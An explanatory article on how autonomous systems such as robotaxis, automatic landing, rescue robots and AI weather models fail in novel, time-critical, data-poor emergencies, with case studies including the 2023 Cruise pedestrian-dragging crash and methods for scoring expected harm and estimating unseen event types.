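# Autonomous systems in emergency response: failing safely when the situation is new, time is short and data are scarce

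## Autonomous systems in emergencies

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions, or issues decisions that others act on, without a person approving each one. Examples include a defibrillator that decides whether a patient needs a shock and a taxi with no driver. Emergencies are difficult for these machines to handle because the situation is often unlike anything the designers prepared for, someone may come to harm within minutes or seconds, and there are few past cases. A machine that fails in an emergency can also leave people worse off than if it had not been there, as when a driverless car stops in front of a fire engine.

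The usual academic definition is a little looser. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) quotes one that covers "software applications, machines, and people" acting with little or no human supervision. Including people makes sense because a pilot, dispatcher or remote adviser is often part of how the system works and how it fails. The review divides the machine's work into four steps. Sensors capture the surroundings, perception software turns the signals into objects such as "pedestrian" or "traffic sign", planning software picks an action, and low-level controllers carry it out. An error at any step affects the steps after it.

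### Built for emergencies, or caught in one

Some autonomous systems exist only for emergencies. The most familiar is the automated external defibrillator, which reads the heart's rhythm through pads on the chest and works out whether a shock would help. On most models a bystander then presses a button to give the shock, but the device will not deliver one unless its analysis shows that it would help. Airports, schools and offices keep defibrillators on the wall for untrained people to use. An international standard sets how accurate the shock decision must be.

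Rescue robots are tracked or legged machines that go into collapsed buildings and tunnels to look for survivors or take measurements. Specialist teams own them, and an operator still steers most of them for most of a mission. Police and fire services fly drones to get pictures of a scene before crews arrive, and a few also use them to carry defibrillators to patients. A person chooses where the drone goes, but it typically holds its course and returns to its launch point on its own. Dispatch software proposes which ambulance to send, and triage software ranks callers or patients by urgency. Control rooms have used rule-based versions for decades; versions that learn from past calls are newer and less common. Such software counts as autonomous wherever staff act on its output without reviewing each decision, even though it moves nothing itself.

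Automatic landing is the example with the clearest numbers. Garmin's Autoland takes over a small aircraft when someone presses a red button, or when it detects a loss of cabin pressure or an incapacitated pilot. It then picks an airport, flies there, makes the radio calls and lands. Autoland is on more than 15 aircraft models (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). It has had one recorded real-world activation since it was first certified in May 2020 (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

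King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* gives the operator's account of the activation on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet out of Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged by itself. It broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, although both pilots were awake and watching. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport.

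Other autonomous systems do everyday work and sometimes encounter emergencies while doing it. Robotaxis are the main case in 2026. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its record in ordinary traffic looks very good on its own figures. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, it reported 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*).

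Those figures are of little use for judging emergencies, because they count crashes that injure someone and leave out a patient whose ambulance waits behind a stationary robotaxi. On 8 July 2026, the US road-safety regulator wrote to driverless-car developers about several cases it had documented in which driverless cars drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026).

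More cases followed the letter. On 6 November a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic so that officers could clear debris from a freeway, and an officer had to steer a cruiser into its path (Police1, *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*). Later that month California ordered Waymo off its freeways. The company linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Roadworks pose a similar problem to emergencies because people have rearranged the road for a few hours and the normal rules no longer fit it.

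### Novelty

Most of these machines now rely on models that learn from examples. Four terms are useful for describing what these models have and have not learned.

*Training data* are the examples a model learns from. A robotaxi's training data might include millions of street scenes but only a handful with a burning building. The *distribution* of the data is how often each kind of input occurs and in what combinations. In city driving, clear air is common and thick smoke is almost absent. An input is *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike the training data, as a smoke-filled street would be for a camera model trained on clear days. The *operational design domain* is the written set of conditions, such as place, weather and traffic, in which a system is designed to work. If a rescue drone's domain includes winds only up to a certain speed, the drone is outside its domain in a stronger wind.

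Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector for European roads to distinguish three causes of failure. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain, so the detector is not expected to read it. A rare European sign is inside the domain but appears in only a few training images. A third sign may be in the training data, but the model fails to learn it because of how the developers tuned the training. A system should not operate outside its domain, while a gap in the data calls for more data and a gap in learning calls for better training. A flooded street in a city where a robotaxi company offers rides is probably best seen as a case of thin data inside the domain, so the company's stated limits do not excuse the failure.

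In what statisticians call a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes while the relation between an input *x* and its correct label *y*, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. The standard example is a model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Similarly, a firefighter in smoke is still a person the car must not hit, but the model has seen very few images like this. Its high accuracy on the old inputs is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it will be on the new ones.

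An autonomous machine's operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed to work in, can be difficult to write down. Fraunhofer IESE's *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain* argues that off-road conditions combine in so many ways that even a simple site needs a vast set of rules. For example, the grip of a rocky surface can change over a day, and sensors do not easily detect the change. Conditions in a collapsed building are surely harder to specify, so buyers should be suspicious of a rescue robot whose operational design domain is only half a page long.

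### Short time to harm

Time to harm is the time left before the situation causes injury or loss if nothing is done. A car at 40 km/h covers about 11 metres a second. If its sensors first detect a fire hose across the road at 50 metres, the car has about four and a half seconds before it reaches the hose, and braking uses up part of that.

The usual way to handle an unfamiliar situation is to ask someone for help. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) explains that when a Waymo car's software cannot decide how to proceed, the car contacts a remote team, which gives advice but does not take over the driving. This works well when the car can wait safely. But it requires an available adviser, a working phone network and enough time for a person to understand the scene, and an emergency can remove all three.

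Whether time is short depends on how the time to harm compares with the time a particular check or consultation takes. At one point on its flight, the Colorado aircraft announced a landing in 19 minutes, which gave the pilots time to watch the system and be ready to take over.

### Rarity

The landing showed that the system can work in a real emergency. Having only one activation across more than 2,500 aircraft is good for aviation, but one case is too few to estimate how often the system would work. Hodge and colleagues note that some safety-critical data are too expensive or dangerous to collect, so staging more cases is not always possible.

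The claim that emergencies are rare is open to serious objection. NHTSA wrote in its letter that emergency scenes are "not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the agency, made much the same point to Axios, saying "California loses power all the time" about the power cut that left Waymo cars stopped at San Francisco intersections in December 2025.

Emergency scenes can be rare for a single car but common for its fleet. Suppose a robotaxi meets an active emergency scene once in 100,000 miles. Waymo adds around 50 million miles a quarter with some 4,000 cars, so a single car would meet one about every two years and the fleet would meet about 500 a quarter. A company of that size should expect emergencies. But the 500 would be spread across many types, such as house fires, floods, police cordons and downed power lines, and some types would occur once or never.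 For example, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* that on 4 July 2026 at least two Waymo cars in San Francisco drove through lit fireworks and an empty car caught fire. Fireworks are predictable on that date, but a training set may still contain very few examples of one burning in the middle of an intersection.

Developers can foresee the kinds of emergency a system will face, but often not the particular situation. It is fair to hold them accountable for anticipating those kinds of emergency, and they also need a plan for situations they did not foresee.

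An engineer can manage novelty alone by having the machine pause and consult, short time alone by preparing the response in advance, and rarity alone by collecting cases over years. When all three occur together, there is no time to consult, a prepared response works only if somebody foresaw the situation, and the cases collected so far may not resemble the next one. More data and testing are therefore useful but not enough, and the design must also specify what the machine does when its normal behaviour is no longer trustworthy.

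### Ways of failing

When a fault occurs, a *fail-safe* system enters a state meant to cause no harm, usually by stopping. A robot digger on a rubble pile is fail-safe if it cuts its own power when its obstacle sensor fails. A *fail-operational* system keeps performing its essential function after a fault, because stopping would cause harm. An automatic landing system that loses a sensor halfway down has to keep flying the plane. According to Fraunhofer IESE, disaster-response robots also often cannot stop mid-task without severe consequences.

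*Graceful failure* means losing function in steps, visibly, and without making the danger greater than it would have been with no system. A search drone that loses its thermal camera, reports the loss and continues with ordinary video fails gracefully. Autoland worked as designed in Colorado, but it has no such steps. The operator called it "binary (all-or-nothing)" and gave that as one reason the pilots left it engaged, along with ice, cloud, mountains and an unexplained loss of pressure.

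Suppliers do not use the terms "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" consistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that work on automated driving, and largely the automotive safety standards too, used both terms without defining them, and that the published definitions it did find were partly ambiguous. A buyer who reads "fail-operational" in a brochure should ask which function continues, after which faults, and for how long.

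### When nothing is broken

Fail-safe and fail-operational both describe a response to a fault. Many failures in emergencies involve no fault at all.

A *component fault* occurs when a part does not do what its specification requires, as with a dead sensor or a crashed program. A system has a *functional insufficiency* when it can behave dangerously even though every part works as specified. For cars, ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies under the name "safety of the intended functionality". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the two sources of danger that ISO 21448 adds, incomplete requirements and insufficiently capable technology. Requirements would be incomplete if nobody had written down what a car should do at a police cordon. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives an example of insufficiently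 capable technology, an object detector that misses too many obstacles. Either weakness can have no effect until a *triggering condition*, some specific feature of the scene, exposes it.

A laser sensor has a fault if its light detector has lost sensitivity with age, but if the detector works perfectly and smoke scatters the beam, the sensor has reached the limit of what it can do. The car may be equally unable to detect its surroundings in both cases. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes this distinction and allows for mixed cases, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside.

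The best recent examples come from floods, and Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026) describes them. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. After it issued a software update, another car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, cars in San Francisco stopped in the water and blocked intersections. The use of a software update suggests that the sensors were not broken, but outsiders cannot tell whether the cars failed to detect the flooding properly or had inadequate instructions for responding to it. The cars also made opposite errors, some by driving into water and others by stopping where they were in the way.

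NHTSA used the same term in July when it said that a car's inability to detect emergency scenes and respond properly "represents a functional insufficiency". Most of the robotaxi incidents here look like functional insufficiencies. A self-test checks for broken parts. If it finds none, a fallback that waits for a fault signal never starts, and the car continues into the fire scene at full confidence. Something else has to trigger the fallback, such as a novelty detector, which scores how unfamiliar the current situation is.

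The SOTIF standard does not settle which behaviour is hazardous. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the standard's definitions are circular, because it explains hazardous behaviour through functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and defines both of those in terms of hazardous behaviour. Someone therefore has to specify what would count as harm in the emergency at hand.

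The work starts with deciding what counts as a safe failure. The next steps are to determine what the data can support, how to detect unfamiliar situations in time, which fallback to build and which decisions to leave to people. The later steps are to plan for many failures at once, set a reliability target and prove that the system meets it, run field trials with responders, and define the conditions under which the system may operate.

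## Deciding what counts as a safe failure

Before designing anything, a team has to decide what the system should do when it can no longer work normally. That depends on the operating state, such as driving with a failed sensor, flying with a lost radio link or standing in the road after a collision. In most states the machine can continue (perhaps more slowly), stop where it is, move aside and then stop, or hand control to a person.

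Handing control to a person is never a complete answer, because the machine has to do something until the person responds. In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which an onboard monitor checks that a zone around the vehicle is free of obstacles, and an operator in a remote control centre takes over decisions or control when necessary. They tested it for parcel delivery in a laboratory and on a test track. The system relies on a fast, low-latency network, so a team that chooses it has to decide what the machine does when the connection fails.

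### Comparing expected harm

One way to compare the responses is by expected harm, which is the average harm a response would cause across all the situations the machine might be in:

H(a) = Σ P(s) × h(a, s), summed over every situation s

Here *a* is a response and *s* is a possible situation. *P(s)* is the probability that *s* is the true situation, given the sensor data, and *h(a, s)* is the harm that *a* would do in *s*. The team lists the possible situations, assigns each a probability, and scores the harm of every response in each one. For each response, they multiply each harm score by the probability of that situation and add the results. The response with the lowest total is the safest by these estimates.

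Take a driverless car that has just hit something and stopped. All the numbers in this example are invented. Staying in the lane costs 1 unit of harm, because the car blocks traffic and someone may run into it. Pulling over costs 0 if nobody is under the car and 100 if somebody is. If *p* is the probability that a person is underneath, then:

H(stay) = 1

H(pull over) = 0 × (1 − p) + 100 × p = 100p

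Pulling over is better only if 100p is less than 1, which means the chance of a person underneath is below 1%. So the car should stay where it is even if the evidence makes it 98% likely that the road under it is clear.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two harms, so nobody has to define the unit. If the car has stopped on a fast road at night and staying there causes 10 units of harm, the threshold rises to 10%.

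The car might also wait while a remote adviser looks through its cameras, and pull over only if the adviser sees nobody. Suppose the adviser never misses a person, and waiting does 0.2 units of harm if nobody is there and 1 unit if someone is, because the car then stays put. The expected harm is 0.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p. At p = 5% this is 0.24, compared with 1 for staying and 5 for pulling over at once. Waiting does less expected harm because the car can still pull over afterwards, whereas nobody can undo the harm of driving over someone.

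The weak part of the method is *P(s)*, because in an unfamiliar situation the probabilities may be little better than guesses. A team can then compare worst cases instead, which in this example are 1 for staying and 100 for pulling over. This still works only if somebody thought to list "person under the car".

### The baseline

A harm score also needs a zero point, and there are at least three candidates.

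A failure can be compared with *no system at all* by asking whether people would have been better off without the machine. If a defibrillator wrongly withholds a shock, the patient is about as well off as they would have been without it, as long as bystanders did not interrupt chest compressions to use it. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine leaves people worse off than if it had not been there.

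Comparing an autonomous system with a competent human makes sense when the system does a job that a person would otherwise do, such as driving a taxi or sending an ambulance, but less sense when it is a robot in a gap too narrow for any human rescuer.

The remaining candidate is *the system working as designed*. Comparing against it measures how much worse a fault has made the outcome, which helps engineers decide what to repair first. But it's a poor basis for approving a system, because it misses every case in which the machine follows its design and the design is wrong.

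Buyers and regulators should probably ask for two of these baselines. A failure should leave people no worse off than they would be without the system and, where a person would otherwise do the job, no worse off than if a competent person had done it. Everyone affected has to count, including the patient in the ambulance behind. The team should set the baseline before design starts, because a supplier who chooses one after an accident can choose whichever makes the system look best.

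### The Cruise collision

The best-documented case of a safety response causing harm involves Cruise, a robotaxi company then majority-owned by General Motors. In January 2024 it gave California's utilities regulator two documents, a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with officials and an engineering review by the consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). Both firms were working for Cruise, and Exponent relied on data from Cruise. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) noted that the engineering review is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Even so, the review's conclusions about the car's behaviour after the impact are unflattering to Cruise.

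At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light at Market Street in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

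Until then the Cruise software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly. It predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but its planning did not account for that possibility. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the software was tracking her only intermittently. She landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her, and Exponent calculated that this was also the last moment when braking could have avoided hitting her. The Cruise car started braking 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at about 18.6 mph.

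The car's front left wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped less than two seconds after the impact. It stayed still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

The car made this second movement because of how its software chose a response to a collision. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the choice depended on who or what else was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay still. To find the point of impact, the software looked up the tracking data from just before the collision. The woman was lying low in the road, and the laser sensors used for this could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a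 side impact.

While a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, a side impact triggered a less severe response, in which the car moves to the outermost lane and stops. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept its position as a place to stop.

Recognising the woman more reliably as a person would not have changed the choice of manoeuvre, because the software already treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian when making that choice. This was a sensible precaution, but the software was wrong about where she was. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

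The dragging ended because of an apparent wheel fault. About 5.8 seconds after the first contact, a mismatch between the left rear wheel and the others put the car into a degraded state that required it to stop immediately, and it came to rest three seconds later. A camera image shows the woman's leg around that wheel, which probably explains the mismatch.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The failure was therefore a functional insufficiency.

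Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, so the car's first collision passes the comparison with a competent human. The second movement fails it, because an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. The second movement also fails the comparison with no system, although another car in that lane might have hit her as well. In its recall report, Cruise judged the car against its intended design. It described the defect as pulling over when that was not "the desired post-collision response", which leaves open whether pulling over after a collision was a good idea at all.

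California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise then recalled its software on 950 vehicles and developed an update that it said would have kept the car stationary. Working out when the problem could recur took about three weeks, partly because the circumstances were so rare. The recall report gives the result of the update and names the subsystem that changed, but it does not explain how the subsystem changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cruise made the software better at locating impacts or made the car stay put more often.

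Quinn Emanuel's report shows how easily a company can leave out what happened after the initial collision. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Staff played or tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The law firm found no evidence of intent to mislead. It blamed, among other things, poor leadership and a fixation on correcting news stories that left out the Nissan. A definition of safe failure that stops at the moment of impact would also leave out the dragging, which the Cruise car caused after the Nissan had caused the first collision.

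Cruise could not have known from its pedestrian collisions whether the chance of a person being under the car after hitting a pedestrian was above or below a threshold like 1%. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation after Cruise had ceased operations, covers 2,759 incident reports that the company identified. Only five involved a collision with a pedestrian. If the October crash was the only one of the five that left someone underneath, the observed rate is 20%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. These five cases also give no support to a design that assumes the road under the car is clear.

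### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the stable stopped state that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot complete its trip is called the *minimal risk condition*. The risk is minimal only in the sense that it is the lowest available once the trip has to end, and it may still be high. Getting there also carries risk, so engineers have a separate term, the *minimal risk manoeuvre*, for the movement that leads to the stop. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) attributes the dragging to such a manoeuvre, attempted with an undetected pedestrian under the car.

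Cruise's response to internal faults shows how a company can define the condition in steps. It had five degraded states:

| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless hidden malfunction | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Complete the trip under tighter limits, then return for repair |
| 3 | Malfunction that puts driving ability at risk | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
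| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving function | Slow gradually while steering out of high-risk areas such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving function | Stop quickly in the lane |

This is a fairly pure example of graceful failure, because the car gives up functions one at a time. But the steps depend on how well the car can still drive, and hardly at all on its surroundings. A car in state 3 pulls over to the side of the road even if it is full of firefighters, unless another part of the software intervenes. For use in emergencies, the team would need a second list that covers the car's surroundings.

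Researchers have worked more on how to stop than on where to stop. In *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, Ackermann (2023) developed a stopping function for the prototype vehicles of UNICARagil, a German research project. The function has its own sensor processing, checks the emergency path for collisions and adjusts the speed along it. Ackermann leaves to future work the evaluation of a situation-dependent minimal risk condition.

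A car also needs a rule for when it may leave the condition. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a person on an electric scooter ran into a stationary, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco on 8 May 2025 and fell to the ground next to it. The robotaxi then started to move, but stopped again without touching the rider, who had minor injuries from the first impact. Zoox suspended its driverless operations for a review and recalled 270 vehicles. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the recall's software update was meant to track nearby pedestrians better and prevent the car from moving when someone is close.

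The Zoox remedy is reasonable, but it still depends on the car detecting the person. Cruise's software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute and lost her when she was thrown to the ground. People who have just been in a collision are often lying down, partly hidden or under something, so a rule that lets the car move when its sensors find nobody relies on those sensors when they are weakest.

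### Scoring what a failed robot would hit

Expected harm can also guide what a machine does before anything goes wrong. A drone that avoids flying over a crowd will do less damage if its motors fail, however it responds. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a score for household robots. They assume that some failures will happen without warning and ask which route would make a failure least harmful, whenever it happened.

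The method divides the robot into its body, the object it carries and the contents of that object. For each part and each thing nearby, it multiplies the probability that the two would interact in a failure by a severity value. Spilling hot coffee on someone gets a higher severity than spilling iced water. The planner then looks for the route with the lowest total:

total cost = motion cost + w × Σ (probability × severity)

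The sum covers every step of the route, every part of the robot and every nearby thing. The weight *w* sets how much extra movement is worth making to avoid one unit of harm.

The method estimates the probability from the area where the part and the object overlap when viewed from above. It divides this area by the part's area and, separately, by the object's area, then takes the larger result, provided that the object is below the part or level with it. A cup held entirely over a laptop scores 1, and a cup halfway over the laptop's edge scores about 0.5.

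In the test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up one object from a table and place it on another. The team gave some of the things on the table a severity of 10 and the others 2, and compared four routes with *w* set to 1. They ran each route 60 times. In each run, there was a 25% chance that the arm would drop its load at a random moment, so each route had about 15 drops.

| Route | Motion cost | Predicted harm | Total cost | Harm observed in simulation |
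|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the predictions generally agree with the simulation, though they acknowledge that routes 1 and 2 do not fit well. The method identified the safest and the most dangerous route, but the predicted harms differ across routes by less than a factor of two, while the observed harms differ by a factor of about 20. Routes 1 and 3 have nearly the same predicted harm, yet the observed harm was about eight times as high on route 1. With so few drops, part of the mismatch between predicted and observed harm may be due to chance.

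The choice of route is more worrying, because a planner using this score would pick route 2, which has the lowest total cost but did the most harm of the four. Route 3's total cost is only 0.012 higher, and it did one fourteenth as much harm. Raising the weight *w* slightly, to above about 1.18, would give route 3 the lowest total cost. When harm estimates are this rough, a small change in an arbitrary weight can determine which route is chosen, so a team should vary its weights and scores before trusting the result.

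The method also requires the robot to know what every nearby object is and how fragile it is. The paper concedes that this is rarely possible in practice, and a robot in a collapsed building would be very unlikely to have that knowledge. The useful part for emergency systems is the question the method raises about each planned movement. Designers can often answer it roughly without a planner, for example by forbidding a drone to hover over the casualty it is filming.

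### One rule or many

Engineers have good arguments both for having the machine always respond to trouble in the same way and for having it vary its response according to the circumstances.

A single rule such as "after a collision, stop and stay stopped" is much easier to verify than Cruise's logic. The software only has to recognise that a collision has happened, which Cruise's car did. Cruise's logic distinguished two kinds of object and four sides of the car, which makes eight combinations even before severity and the map are considered. Testers have to show that the software identifies each combination correctly and responds to it correctly. Correct identification is harder to show, and the Cruise car got the identification wrong.

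Stopping can itself do harm. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a car should not stop on a railway crossing, in rising water or across the exit of a fire station. During the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, many robotaxis applied a cautious rule at the same time and stood at intersections. Dispatch software that shuts down when it meets an unusual call is safe only if staff can take over its work.

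With perfect information, choosing by context can never do worse than a fixed rule, because it picks the best response in each situation. In the invented collision example with a 5% chance of someone underneath, a car with perfect information would pull over in 95% of cases, causing no harm, and stay in the other 5%. Its expected harm would be 0.05 units, compared with 1 for always staying. But if the software misses more than about 19% of the people who are underneath, always staying is better, even if the software never raises a false alarm. If the chance of someone underneath is 20%, that limit falls to about 4%.

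So the choice depends on how well the system can tell the situations apart when it has to act. The evidence from Cruise suggests that it cannot do this well enough when someone is hidden under a car after a crash. It is more likely to succeed at a railway crossing, because the crossing is in a fixed place and the car's map can include it, although maps also contain errors, as Cruise's mislabelled lane shows.

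A sensible compromise is to make one response the default and require positive evidence for any exception. A car that has hit anything other than a vehicle would stay still until a person confirms that it can move. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same suggestion and argues that waiting for remote confirmation would have prevented the dragging. Two remote operators who could have helped seem to have been watching. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one saw the woman thrown onto the car and the other saw that it "was already pulling over to the side". The design gave them no chance to intervene, because the car stood still for less than a tenth of a second.

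The exceptions should be few enough to test one by one, and each needs a written explanation of why stopping would be worse. The team also has to decide how long the machine waits if no adviser answers. After a collision with a pedestrian, the car should probably wait until responders arrive, since they can look underneath it.

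## Finding out what the data can support

Cruise's five pedestrian collisions were too few to show how often a person ends up under the car. Teams that build emergency systems usually have too few cases of many situations, so they need to audit their data before relying on a model trained on it. In the audit, they list the kinds of situation the system may meet, count the real cases of each and check whether anything else can make up for the missing ones.

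### Estimating the chance of something new

A log of past incidents can also give an estimate of what is missing from it. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next case is of a kind never seen ≈ N₁ / n

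Here *n* is the number of cases in the log and *N₁* is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If an ambulance service has logged 400 incidents and 60 kinds appear once, the estimate is 60/400, or 15%.

We can see why this works by removing each of the 400 incidents from the log in turn and checking whether the other 399 include one of the same kind. For exactly 60 incidents, they do not. So 15% would have been new to a log of all the others, and the next incident is in nearly the same position.

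The algebra gives the same result. If kind *j* has probability *pⱼ*, the expected chance of a new kind after *n* cases is Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ, and the expected value of N₁/n is Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹. Corresponding terms differ by one factor of (1 − pⱼ), which is close to 1 for a rare kind. With 400 cases, the estimate is too high on average by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Random variation adds a larger error. The bounds in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) imply a typical error of about 4 percentage points for 400 cases under the least favourable conditions.

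If each incident has a 15% chance of being a new kind, a service that handles 20 incidents a week has about a 96% chance of facing at least one new kind that week.

Kinds with only one or two past cases are hardly better covered than kinds with none. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to them by setting a minimum number of cases that each kind needs. The Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of kinds seen exactly *r* times as (r + 1) × Nᵣ₊₁ / n. Suppose the same log has 35 kinds that appear twice and 20 that appear three times. The next incident then has a 17.5% chance (2 × 35/400) of being a kind seen once and a 15% chance (3 × 20/400) of being a kind seen twice. Together with the 15% for new kinds, this means that nearly half of future incidents will be of a kind with fewer than three past cases.

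The estimate depends on how finely the team divides incidents into kinds. It is 100% if every incident counts as its own kind, and zero if all of them are grouped together as "emergencies". A workable rule is to put two incidents in the same kind when they produce similar sensor readings and call for the same response. The team should choose the rule before counting, and two people should sort a sample independently to see whether they agree.

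The estimate also covers only the total probability of unseen outcomes. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that results of this type do not give the probability of each one. The 15% might be spread over a hundred kinds of outcome or ten thousand, and the estimate does not show how much harm any of them would do.

### Why a disaster breaks the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the cases are independent and all come from the same distribution. A disaster violates both assumptions.

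Cases from one disaster are not independent, because one storm can produce dozens of similar calls. Suppose 100 of the 400 incidents came from a single storm and fell into ten kinds found nowhere else in the log. Each of those kinds has about ten cases and looks well covered, although the service has seen it in only one event. If the team counts each kind once per event, the storm contributes ten entries instead of 100, and all ten count as kinds seen once. The estimate rises from 60/400 (15%) to 70/310 (about 23%).

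Counting by event does not help when the distribution changes. A robotaxi's log from ordinary weeks might contain a handful of intersections with dead traffic lights, but during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, cars met them across whole neighbourhoods. The 15% therefore applies to ordinary operation, and a team should not use it to predict what will happen after an earthquake.

As a simple check, the team can calculate the estimate from all but the latest year of the log and compare it with the share of new kinds among the next few dozen incidents. If the real share is much higher, conditions are changing too fast for the estimate to be useful.

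### Removing the strongest storms

A system can also meet a familiar kind of event at a strength missing from its data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by deleting strong cyclones from a weather model's training data. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is too rare to appear in the record.

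The model, FourCastNet, predicts the global weather six hours ahead and then uses its own output to predict the next six hours, and so on. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The team used the years 1979 to 2015 and measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They made five versions of the training data:

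| Training data | What the team removed | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | 25% of the samples, none with strong cyclones | About as good as with full data |
| No strong cyclones | The 25% of samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, roughly Categories 3 to 5 | Far too weak |
| None in the western Pacific | Samples with strong cyclones there | Much better in that ocean than with no strong cyclones, but worse than with full data |
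| None in the North Atlantic | Samples with strong cyclones there | The same pattern |

They trained five models on each version and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, which is roughly Category 5 in this dataset. The models trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, these models predicted it would weaken.

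Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows what this would mean for a warning service. Its winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on data that included strong storms reached Category 5 pressure, though about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms showed a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output suggested an error.

Standard accuracy scores did not reveal the problem either. The models trained without strong cyclones did as well as those trained on the full data on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of strong ones. Average scores can hide other rare failures too. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, predicted typhoon paths better overall than physics-based models between 2020 and 2024 but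 did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly.

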